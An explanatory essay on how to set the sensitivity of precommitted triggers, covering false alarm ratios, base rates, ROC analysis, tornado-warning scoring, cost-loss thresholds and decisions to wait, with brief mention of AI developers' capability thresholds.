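# False alarms and missed alarms: how to set the sensitivity of a precommitted trigger

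## What a trigger is and the two ways it can go wrong

A precommitted trigger is a rule, set in advance, that ties a specific response to a specific observation. For example, a stock exchange halts trading when an index falls by a set percentage, and the committee overseeing a clinical trial recommends stopping it when interim results cross a boundary that the trial's designers chose at the start. Missile-warning crews, health agencies, bank supervisors and severe-weather forecasters work under similar rules, and some AI developers have adopted them in the past few years. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes the AI version as a commitment that if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must if necessary delay deployment or development until it does.

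A trigger has an indicator (the quantity somebody observes), a threshold (the value of that quantity at which the trigger fires) and a response. The indicator is only an indirect measure of the event that people worry about. In Karnofsky's main example, the event is that a model becomes able to talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, because novices would have to build and release the weapon. Developers mostly give the model easier tests instead, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that has memorised similar questions may then cause a false alarm, and a dangerous model may go undetected because its testers prompted it badly.

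The alternative to a trigger is case-by-case judgment, in which officials wait for the evidence and then decide what it means and what to do. This lets them consider facts that nobody foresaw when writing a rule. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, retell the story of a formula that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies tomorrow, when the clinician knows he has just broken his leg. But officials can also use case-by-case judgment to put off an unwelcome step, and Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, present triggers as a way to hold US land agencies to their promises.

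A written rule is not necessarily binding. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011), an earlier version of the same research, found that some agencies had tied their triggers to detailed, legally binding actions, while other agencies' triggers led only to a list of possible measures. According to the paper, the hardest question was where to set the trigger, and much of the controversy was about how much precaution to build in.

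### The four outcomes and the rates that describe them

A trigger is right when it fires in time for an event, or when it does not fire and there is no event. It can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires without the event, as when US warning computers in 1980 displayed Soviet missiles that nobody had launched. A miss occurs when the trigger does not fire for an event, or fires too late to help. The table shows the four outcomes, with counts for a hypothetical trigger meant to detect an event that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 periods.

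| In 100,000 periods | The event occurs | The event does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | Hit: 95 | False alarm: 999 | 1,094 |
| The trigger stays silent | Miss: 5 | Correct silence: 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is how often the event occurs, regardless of any indicator reading. In this example it is 100 periods in 100,000. The hit rate is the share of events for which the trigger fired in time, here 95 of 100. Medical writers call that share "sensitivity", which can be confusing because a trigger's sensitivity ordinarily means how easily it fires.

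Two more figures describe the false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of uneventful periods in which the trigger fires, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. The false alarm ratio is the share of all alarms that turn out false, here 999 of 1,094, or 91%. An engineer who reports 1% and a duty officer who complains of 91% are both right about the same trigger.

Even specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, a 2009 correction, looked at 26 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals that used either term and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It also corrected *False alarms and close calls*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, which had given 0.76 as the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings when that number is the false alarm ratio. The Japan Meteorological Agency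 (2019) defines the false alarm ratio as above, but adds that some calculations divide by the total number of forecasts instead. For the invented trigger, dividing that way changes the result from 91% to 1%, so a reader needs to know the denominator to interpret a published false alarm figure.

Forecasters have a practical reason to like the ratio, since they can calculate it from just a list of alarms and what followed each one. The false-positive rate, by contrast, requires a count of the times when nothing happened and no alarm fired. For a trigger that someone watches continuously, that count depends on whether one divides the record into hours or days.

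### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

false alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*]

When the event is rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is close to one, so there are far more chances for a false alarm than for a hit. Raising the hit rate hardly helps. If the invented trigger had caught all 100 events, 91% of its alarms would still have been false. Lowering the false-positive rate does help, but it has to fall a long way. For half the alarms to be true, the trigger could fire in only 95 of the 99,900 quiet periods, a rate just below one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, alarms for a rare event are more often true than false only when the false-positive rate is below the base rate multiplied by the hit rate.

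If the event occurs in one period out of ten, the same trigger, with the same two rates, produces alarms of which only about 9% are false. So a trigger's false alarm ratio in one setting does not apply to settings where the event is more or less common.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to show how badly people judge this by intuition. The test gives the right answer for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considers a hypothetical computer network that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. Even if the detector catches every break-in, a third of its alarms are false when the false-positive rate is one in 100,000, and about 98% are false when it is one in 1,000.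 Lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it reduces the share of true alarms from 66% to 58%.

Silence, by contrast, is very reliable when events are rare. Only 5 of the 98,906 silent periods in the table contained an event. This is weaker evidence for the trigger than it seems, because a broken trigger that never fired would also be right in 99.9% of its silent periods. The broken trigger would even score higher on "proportion correct", a crude measure of the share of all periods that a trigger gets right, with 99.9% against 99.0% for the working trigger.

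A high false alarm ratio does not prove that somebody set the threshold badly. If each period is a day, the invented trigger fires about four times a year and gives a true warning about once every three years. That may be well worth accepting if the response causes an hour's inconvenience, but probably not if it closes a port. The forecast-verification guide published by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a missed event are so serious that deliberately forecasting fog too often may be justified.

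### Moving the threshold or improving the indicator

There are two ways to change a trigger's errors, and they have different effects. Swets and colleagues explain them using eye pressure, which doctors measure to look for glaucoma. In their simplified example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats 30 and above as positive will miss some diseased eyes and wrongly flag some healthy ones. No other threshold between 10 and 40 would eliminate both errors.

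Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. The same authors illustrate this with a radiologist who follows up every woman whose estimated chance of breast cancer is above 5%. This finds 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers but falsely alarms 50 of every 100 women without cancer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much finding more cancers matters compared with avoiding false alarms, which a mammogram can't determine.

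A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of rates for a single indicator at every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the trigger almost never fires, to the top right, where it is so lenient that the trigger almost always fires. For a useful indicator, the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each additional hit brings more false alarms than the last. A useless indicator gives a straight diagonal line, along which the two rates rise equally. The better the indicator, the closer its curve passes to the top left corner, where the trigger would catch every event and never fire without one.

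The curve comes from signal detection theory, which the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed in the 1950s (Acoustics Today, 2021). In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) described an observer who watches a fluctuating voltage for a fixed interval and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. A radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft has the same problem. Psychologists used the theory in experiments on hearing and sight. According to Glahn (2004), Ian Mason had brought the curve into meteorology by the early 1980s, building on Swets's work.

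The theory also supplies a measure of how good an indicator is, whatever the threshold. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard version, which assumes that readings with and without the event follow two normal curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-positive rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The two breast-screening thresholds give 1.68 and 1.64, near enough the same number. The radiologist has moved along one curve, and the mammograms are no more informative than before.

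The invented trigger has a *d′* of 3.97, which is very good. Given one eventful and one quiet period to compare, its indicator would pick out the eventful one more than 99 times in 100, yet 91% of the trigger's alarms are false. Swets (1988), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, considered it a virtue of ROC analysis that the base rate does not influence it. This is useful for comparing indicators, but it also means that someone who has to answer the alarms can't judge from an impressive ROC curve alone how many of them will be true.

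If the trigger's owner raises the threshold until the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the hit rate on the same curve drops to about 81%. Over 100,000 periods, false alarms fall from 999 to roughly 100 and make up only 55% of all alarms, but misses rise from 5 to 19. These figures depend on the far tails of two idealized normal curves, where real data are scarcest. An agency that has faced three real events and caught all three cannot tell whether its hit rate is 95% or 70%.

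Improving the indicator moves the trigger to a higher curve, so its owner can have fewer errors of one kind without more of the other, or fewer of both. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment by a team that included Swets, in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided, then again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-positive rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. Alternatively, they could have kept the old hit rate and cut the false-positive rate to 8%. In a referral hospital where 320 of 1,000 patients have cancer, that means 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues warn that the gain may since have shrunk, because a gentler biopsy had made false alarms less serious, radiologists had probably become more lenient in response, and the two curves are closer together at the lenient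 end.

Moving a threshold only takes a decision, while improving an indicator takes research, time and usually money. This is perhaps why so many arguments about triggers are about thresholds. Those arguments are hard to settle by instinct. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Bombs are so rare that the screener should demand strong evidence before stopping a bag, but missing one would be so terrible that weak evidence should be enough. People choose poorly when these considerations conflict and events are very rare, which is a good reason to calculate the threshold beforehand.

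Before doing the arithmetic, anyone setting or judging a trigger must decide which alarms count as false, because every rate above depends on that count. The next step is to work out the costs of the two errors and the threshold they imply, and to look at the error rates that existing regimes have accepted in practice. A trigger that is checked repeatedly needs an allowance for the repeated checks, and a trigger for an irreversible response needs a second check before anyone acts. People who receive false alarms may or may not stop responding, and they may want to know why the alarm was raised, as happened after the 2009 influenza pandemic declaration. The last step is to revise the threshold based on its record, and AI developers have the least to go on because their capability thresholds are recent.

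## Deciding which alarms count as false

An alarm log may use a single "false" column for at least five different cases. A device or data feed may have failed. The device may have worked but picked up something harmless. The event may have happened just outside the place or time the alarm covered, or it may have been mild. Or people may have acted on the alarm and prevented the event. Whoever keeps the log must choose which of these to count as false, and that choice alone can halve the false alarm ratio.

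Alarms caused by equipment failures or technicians' mistakes are the easiest to agree to call false. In Carnation, Washington, a crew working on a flood-warning siren set it off by accident, and it sounded for more than 40 minutes. According to Nautilus, this was the first of eight false alarms there in four years. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007) uses "false alarm" only in this sense, for a random activation when there is no threat. Such alarms are no reason to raise a threshold, because the indicator never reached it.

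An alarm set off by something real but harmless is different from a malfunction, because the equipment worked correctly. In 1995 Russian radar operators tracked a real rocket off Norway, but it was carrying scientific instruments. An indicator that can distinguish research rockets from missiles would be a better fix than a higher threshold.

A near miss is an event that falls just outside the alarm's limits, such as a tornado that touches down a mile beyond the warned area. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* instead uses the term for an event without a warning that could have caused harm but did not, so "close call" is less ambiguous.

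People disagree about whether an alarm was false when the predicted event happens but turns out to be milder than expected. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, for instance, critics disputed whether a disease has to be severe to count as a pandemic.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that members of the public varied widely in how they described a false alarm. The paper also notes that US forecasters have no official way of telling people afterwards that a tornado warning was false, so residents judge from what they saw themselves.

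### How forecasters score a tornado warning

A US tornado warning typically lasts about half an hour and covers an area that a forecaster draws on a map. Under the National Weather Service's 2011 scoring rules, a confirmed tornado anywhere inside that area during that time verifies the warning. Otherwise, the warning is a false alarm. Those rules have since been replaced, but Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) give the same definition as the current one in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. The agency's goal is a false alarm ratio of 71% or less, which it met in 9 of the 12 years they examined.

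Barnes and colleagues argued in their 2007 paper *False alarms and close calls* that this all-or-nothing scoring misrepresents both the number of real false alarms and the ability of forecasters, who get no credit for coming close. Suppose a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area. The office gets a false alarm for the warning and a miss for the tornado, although its forecaster picked the right storm at about the right time. If the forecaster had instead warned of a storm that soon fell apart, the office would have got only the false alarm.

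Their alternative is a model of warning accuracy that includes close calls as well as hits, misses and false alarms. An office using it would count close calls separately, so readers could see how many of its unverified warnings had some real danger nearby. The office would also have to define how near the danger must be to count as a close call.

The agency already gives partial credit when it scores detection, but not when it calculates the false alarm ratio. Since October 2007 it has divided each tornado into one-minute segments and counted the share that fell under a warning. In an example from the 2011 rules, a tornado lasts from 1:00 to 1:05 and leaves the warned area after 1:01, so two of its six segments count and the office scores 33.3%.

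### One set of warnings, three ratios

Bohlmann, Flournoy and Krocak, in *Investigating Intra-Storm False Alarm Tornado Warnings During Tornado Outbreaks*, provide data for testing the close-call idea. They matched 724 warnings from seven outbreaks to individual storms. By the official definition, 427 of the warnings were false, but half of those were for storms that produced a tornado at some other time. The table applies three definitions to the same warnings.

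| Warnings that count as false | Number | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All warnings without a tornado in the warned area and time | 427 | 59% |
| The same, except where the storm produced a tornado later | 312 | 43% |
| Only warnings for storms that never produced a tornado | 213 | 29% |

The middle definition seems the most defensible. A storm that will produce a tornado in an hour is dangerous, so people have some reason to be grateful for the warning. But 99 of the false alarms came after the storm's last tornado, when forecasters did not know the danger had passed. Counting those as close calls would hide a weakness that Bohlmann and colleagues single out as a gap in forecasters' knowledge.

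Under a looser definition, an office would not count a false alarm on any day when it confirmed a tornado somewhere in its area. This would have removed about two-thirds of tornado false alarms from 2000 to 2004. Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson (2010), whose first author is a different Barnes, found that only 31.6% fell on days when the local office confirmed no tornado in its area.

Scoring by area pushes the ratio the other way. Stumpf and Smith, in *New Warning Verification Techniques for FACETs*, note that a single tornado report verifies even a very large warning, though most of the warned area had no tornado. They instead lay a grid over the map and score every square kilometre in every minute. The National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) tried grid scoring on the warnings for one Alabama storm. Under official scoring, the warnings were perfect, with a false alarm ratio of zero and a critical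 success index (hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms) of 1.00. On the grid, the index fell to 0.20.

Smaller warnings do better under grid scoring, but only up to a point. NSSL's *The Benefits of Geospatial Warning Verification* compares warnings of different sizes. Warnings of 40 kilometres caught everything but had a false alarm ratio of 92%. Shrinking them to 10 kilometres reduced the ratio to 68% and barely lowered the hit rate. At 3 kilometres the ratio was 30%, but the hit rate dropped to 64%.

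Which alarms should count as false depends on the purpose of the count. Close calls matter when judging forecasters' skill, because warning of the wrong part of a dangerous storm is a smaller mistake than warning of a harmless storm. They matter much less when adding up costs, since a factory that stops work for a close call loses the same half hour as it would for any other false alarm. A family sheltering in a part of a large warned area where nothing happens may well remember the warning as a false alarm, even if the official record lists it as a hit.

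### When the response prevents the event

False alarms are hardest to identify when the response to an alarm is meant to prevent the event it warns of. Tornado forecasters don't face this problem, because no warning can stop a tornado. But if a health agency closes schools and the epidemic fades, or a supervisor forces a bank to raise capital and the bank survives, the record looks the same whether the response worked or the alarm was false.

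Sometimes the scorer can avoid the problem by checking for the hazard instead of the harm. US forecasters issue red flag warnings when the weather and dry vegetation would let wildfires spread. Under the National Weather Service's 2011 rules, scorers check whether the weather met the criteria and ignore the number of fires. Residents who heed the warning can avoid starting a fire, but they can't change the weather, so their caution doesn't make a correct warning count as false.

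But such a score does not measure whether the warning did any good. Bewley and colleagues criticised the Weather Service's parent agency for having no official measure of the lives or money that tornado warnings save. The agency replied that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, so a measure based on deaths would rest on very few events.

Where the response changes the hazard itself, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it. One way is to compare towns that responded with similar towns that didn't, such as those that kept their schools open. This works badly if the towns differed to begin with, or if one town's precautions protected its neighbours. A model can also project the event without the response. But if the same model raised the alarm, its projection is hardly independent evidence, so the forecast should at least be on record before the response starts. A further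 check is to compare places that acted late or only partly with places that acted fully. If the response prevented harm, the first group should have suffered more.

Sceptics reasonably object that "we prevented it" can excuse any alarm. An agency that counts disasters as hits and quiet periods as successes can never be wrong. PrepareCenter compares a warning to fire insurance, which isn't a waste just because the house didn't burn down. The comparison is fair for a single warning, but it doesn't excuse a bad forecaster's record over many warnings. When forecasters give a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time, and anyone with the records can check.

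The claim of prevention therefore needs to be testable. Its defenders should say beforehand where harm ought to appear if the response is absent or weak, and drop the claim if it doesn't appear there. Unclear cases can go into a separate column. Suppose that of ten alarms, four were hits, three were plainly false and three may have prevented the event. The false alarm ratio is then between 30% and 60%, and publishing that range is better than picking the end that suits the agency.

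### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide finding and repairing the faulty code. When the date came, there were few serious failures.

On one reading, the repairs worked. The fault was real. In the 1990s a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed on credit cards that expired in 2000, and engineers saw programs fail when they set test clocks forward. Some faults went unrepaired. In early 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, got mothers' ages wrong and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

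On the other reading, most of the money was wasted. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses did almost nothing. If the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested, they should have been in serious trouble in January 2000, and they were not.

This is the right kind of evidence, but the comparison is imperfect. Russia depended less on computers, and latecomers could install commercial software that the manufacturers had already corrected, largely at earlier customers' expense. A bank running its own thirty-year-old code didn't have that option. So the latecomers' experience is better evidence that they could safely wait than that nobody needed to act.

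Much of the disagreement comes from treating two alarms as one. The alarm about wrong results in billing, payroll and medical records was sound, and the Sheffield case shows the kind of harm that repairs probably prevented elsewhere. The alarm about collapsing power grids and transport has much less support, since the countries that prepared least did not lose power. The argument afterwards would have been shorter if governments had written down beforehand which of these they were predicting.

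### What to write down in advance

A definition of a false alarm should start by specifying which events count. The Weather Service's 2011 rules let users count a tornado warning as correct only if a tornado occurs, or also if damaging hail or wind occurs. A warning followed by damaging hail but no tornado can therefore be scored as either false or correct.

The definition of a false alarm needs a geographic boundary and a margin. Stumpf and Smith widen each tornado report by 5 kilometres, partly because reports are imprecise and partly because people that close to a tornado might reasonably expect a warning.

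Whoever sets the time window must also decide whether a late alarm counts as a hit. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that forecasters issued warnings before touchdown for 50% of the tornadoes in 2016. Including warnings issued while the tornado was already on the ground raises the figure to 64%. Those later warnings count as hits only if people farther along the path still had time to act.

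Setting a minimum severity for events keeps trivial ones from dominating the record. *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* criticizes the official measures for ignoring a tornado's intensity rating. Of the roughly 1,400 US tornadoes in an average year, Bewley and colleagues count about 1,170 that do only light to moderate damage and 44 that do severe damage or worse. An office could therefore miss most of the severe ones and still have a respectable hit rate.

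Preferably, someone other than the people who issued an alarm should score it. For red flag warnings, the local forecast office scores its own, and under the 2011 rules an experienced forecaster's opinion decided the score wherever there were no weather observations. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022) bars managers from using the scores as criteria for rating individual forecasters, which removes one temptation to inflate them.

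Outside scrutiny still helps. Bewley and colleagues, at an independent research institute, found that the agency had changed how it calculated warning time in fiscal year 2008 but kept publishing the old definition. Forecasters issued a warning for one tornado near Dallas seven minutes after it touched down. The warning time was zero under the published definition but 2.65 minutes under the agency's new method.

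## Working out the threshold from the costs of the two errors

Once somebody has decided which alarms count as false, the right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Meteorologists work this out with the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. Allan Murphy developed much of its theory in the 1960s and 1970s. The basic model covers a single choice between paying for a response now and risking a larger loss.

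### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of responding, *L* the loss if the event occurs without a response, and *e* the fraction of *L* that a response prevents. Textbooks often leave out *e*, which assumes that the response works perfectly. Let *p* be the probability of the event given the latest reading of the indicator. The table shows what each outcome costs, using *C* = 1, *L* = 50 and *e* = 0.5 as an example.

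| | The event occurs | The event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | *C* + (1 − *e*)*L* = 26 | *C* = 1 |
| Do not respond | *L* = 50 | 0 |

Someone who responds always pays *C*, and with probability *p* also suffers the part of the loss that the response can't prevent. The expected cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Without a response it is *pL*. Responding is therefore cheaper on average when

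*pL* > *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves *peL* > *C*, so the rule is to respond when

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

In the example the threshold is 1/25, or 4%. If the probability is exactly 4% on 25 separate occasions, the event should occur on about one of them. Responding every time costs 25 and prevents a loss of 25, so it breaks even, although 24 of the 25 alarms are false.

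That ratio of 24 to 1 applies only to alarms right at the threshold. Stronger readings are more often right, so the trigger as a whole should produce fewer than 24 false alarms per hit. If it produces more than that over the long run, either the threshold is too low or somebody is overestimating the probabilities.

Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from earlier studies of real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At a ratio of 0.125, a council should send out the gritters when the chance of ice is above one in eight. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies the version with partial prevention to ice on power equipment. In its illustrative example, sending a crew costs $50,000 and the loss is $400,000, so the threshold would be 12.5% if the crew could prevent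 all of the loss and 25% if it could prevent half.

### The same rule as a likelihood ratio

Often nobody has a probability to compare with the threshold, only a reading from an instrument or a test. Green and Swets dealt with this case in their 1966 textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Their rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the reading is when the event is coming than when it isn't. With *b* as the base rate, the trigger should fire when the likelihood ratio is above

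[(1 − *b*)/*b*] × [*C*/(*eL* − *C*)]

The first bracket is the odds against the event before anyone looks at the indicator. The second is the extra cost of a false alarm divided by the extra cost of a miss. A false alarm costs 1 more than a correct silence, and a miss costs 24 more than a hit (50 versus 26). If the base rate is 1%, the threshold is 99 × 1/24, or about 4.1.

By Bayes' rule, this is the same threshold as before. The odds of the event start at 1 to 99. A reading that is 4.125 times as likely with the event as without it raises them to 4.125 to 99, which is 1 to 24, or a probability of 4%.

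### How the threshold moves

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Respond when *p* is above | False alarms per real event, at the threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 24 | 4.1 |
| Response costs 2 instead of 1 | 8% | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Loss is 100 instead of 50 | 2% | 49 | 2.0 |
| Response prevents 90% of the loss | 2.2% | 44 | 2.3 |
| Response prevents 10% of the loss | 20% | 4 | 24.8 |
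| Base rate is 0.1% | 4% | 24 | 41.6 |
| Base rate is 10% | 4% | 24 | 0.4 |

The effectiveness of the response matters just as much as the severity of the event, though people who argue for a sensitive trigger usually talk about severity. If the response prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, however frightening the event. If it prevents less than a fiftieth, it costs more than it could save, and the trigger should never fire.

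The base rate doesn't affect the threshold for *p*, but it greatly affects how much evidence is needed to reach it. In the last row, the probability of the event is already above 4% before anyone takes a reading, so the sensible default is to respond. The indicator is then useful mainly for showing when it is safe not to respond.

*C* should include all the losses from a false alarm, not only the expense of responding. If false alarms make people less willing to respond next time, *C* should include that loss too, though it is hard to estimate.

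### Losses that nobody can price or undo

This rule requires a price for the loss, and the obvious objection is that some losses have none. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018), a paper about the European weather centre's forecasts, applies the rule to disaster relief and calls pricing suffering and death "distasteful but necessary". There is a good argument for that view, since any threshold above zero means accepting some chance of the loss to avoid some cost. An official who refuses to name a price therefore still uses one implicitly. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because the threshold then falls to zero and the trigger fires all the time.

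The best threshold depends heavily on the prices assigned to the two errors. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), the best threshold for a warning depends on the values given to lives, rebuilding and traffic disruption. Because these values vary by region, the paper presents its threshold as conditional on its cost assumptions, not as a general recommendation.

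The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, which is of little help to someone whom a single loss would ruin. Class notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that the probability of a catastrophe may be below the cost-loss ratio even though the catastrophe could bankrupt the client.

The usual remedy is to replace money with utility, a scale on which each further loss of the same size hurts more than the one before. Suppose the decision-maker in the example has total wealth of 60, and losing half of whatever remains always hurts equally (logarithmic utility). An unprevented event would leave 10. The decision rule is still a threshold, but it falls from 4% to about 1.4%, so 73 false alarms per real event are now worth accepting at the margin.

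Some people would prefer a minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example the worst outcome costs 26 with a response and 50 without one, so minimax means responding at every probability, however small, which is unworkable for a trigger. A milder version considers only the probabilities that the evidence leaves open. If analysts can say only that *p* is between 1% and 10%, they work out the costs at 10% and respond. This means comparing the top of the range with the ordinary threshold.

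This is a reasonable form of precaution when the response does little harm and can be reversed. A drawback is that the less the analysts know, the more often they respond. And if the response could itself do irreparable harm, as a missile launch would, considering the worst case no longer clearly favors either responding or holding back.

### An unknown base rate

For a rare event the base rate may be little more than a guess. If the years are independent, eighty years without an event are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any annual rate from zero to about 3.7%. People often haven't counted events even where they could. Meehl and Rosen complained in 1955 that reports on psychological tests virtually never included base rates, so nobody could tell whether a test led to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would.

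Misjudging the base rate can lead to far more false alarms than the owner expects. Suppose the designers of the example trigger believe the base rate is 1% and set it to fire at a likelihood ratio of 4.1, but the true rate is 0.1%. An alarm that just reaches the threshold then has only a 0.4% probability of being real. Among such alarms, the owner gets about 242 false alarms per real event while expecting 24.

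The best reply is to work with ranges. If *C* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, *L* from 25 to 100 and *e* from 0.3 to 0.7, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.7% to 27%. Even a range this wide settles many cases. A 40% chance justifies responding on any of these assumptions, and a 0.1% chance on none of them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, makes a related point about *p*: a wrong estimate adds cost only when it leads to a different action from the true probability. For chances that fall within the range, the owner can narrow it by studying whichever input is easiest to pin down. The owner should publish the range along with the threshold. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* found that assumptions about losses and prevention costs often substantially changed the conclusions about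 a forecast's value.

### When one group pays and another benefits

The rule adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. If a mayor evacuates a beach town, hotels lose a week's bookings, while most of the benefit goes to people in the lowest houses. Each group would choose a different threshold if it considered only its own interests. In the example, someone who pays the whole cost of the response but would suffer only a tenth of the loss would wait for a 40% chance, while someone who pays only a tenth of the cost but would suffer the whole loss would respond at 0.4%.

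Weather forecasters can partly avoid the problem by publishing probabilities and letting users choose their own thresholds. Richardson found that, for rain five days ahead, a yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 about 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but gave no benefit to those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts benefited a much wider range of users.

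A town needs a single evacuation threshold, so somebody has to decide how much each group's losses count. Compensating the hotels wouldn't reduce the total cost of a false alarm, but it would give their owners less reason to fight for a high threshold. It would also make sense to keep the decision away from anyone who would suffer losses from only one of the two errors.

### Waiting for a better reading

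Besides responding or not responding, there is often a third option, which is to wait for more evidence. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) uses the example of an organiser who can cancel a Saturday event cheaply on Thursday, or at a higher price on Friday with a better forecast. The organiser works backwards from Friday's decision. Besides Thursday's weather forecast, this requires the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel, and the chance of bad weather on Saturday if Friday's forecast isn't that bad.

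In the running example, suppose today's probability is 6%, above the 4% threshold. A better reading tomorrow has a one-in-five chance of raising it to 30% and will otherwise show that there is no danger. Responding today has an expected cost of 2.5, including the loss it can't prevent. Waiting has a lower expected cost, 2.3, even if a response tomorrow would prevent only 30% of the loss instead of 50%. Over 100 such occasions, waiting also reduces false alarms from 94 to 14. But if a response tomorrow would prevent less than about 23% of the loss, responding today is better.

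*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* found that officials who will accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76% of evacuations to be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. They have to decide while the storm is still far away and its track is uncertain. Reducing the lead time from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) used more recent forecasts and found that in some regions each six hours cut from the lead time could lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Better roads and quicker evacuation plans may therefore reduce false alarms by shortening the lead time, even if forecasts don't improve.

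The gain from merely planning for future forecasts is smaller. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, compared such planning with reapplying the ordinary rule at each update, and found expected savings of up to 8% for hypothetical decision-makers in Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. Jewson and colleagues tested their method on real temperature forecasts and found it led to better decisions overall than three simpler methods, though the best of the three did better for some combinations of costs.

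If a precommitted trigger allows waiting, people can keep finding respectable reasons to wait and never respond. The rule should therefore state which new reading is worth waiting for, when it will arrive and what happens if it doesn't. One way to do this is to set two thresholds, with the higher one for acting early. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, worked out such a pair for heavy rain in New South Wales. They assumed that withdrawing an early warning was 15 times as bad as not having issued one. On that assumption, forecasters who warn at a 25% chance one day ahead should warn two days ahead only at 35% or 40%, depending on the forecasting system.

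### Reading the cost ratio from an existing threshold

The rule also works in reverse. If an agency responds whenever the probability is above *p*, it is acting as though a miss were (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false alarm. In Swets and colleagues' example, a radiologist who follows up women whose chance of cancer is above 5% is treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up. With a 2% threshold, the figure is 49. It is easier for doctors and patients to discuss which of these ratios is closer to the truth than whether the threshold is "too cautious".

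*Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) examined how 28 emergency physicians decided which patients needed trauma care. The ratio of benefits to harms implied by their decisions ran from 16 to 45 for the middle 90% of the distribution. A ratio of 16 means acting when the chance that a patient needs trauma care is roughly 6%, and a ratio of 45 means acting at roughly 2%. The threshold applied to a patient therefore depended on which physician was on duty.

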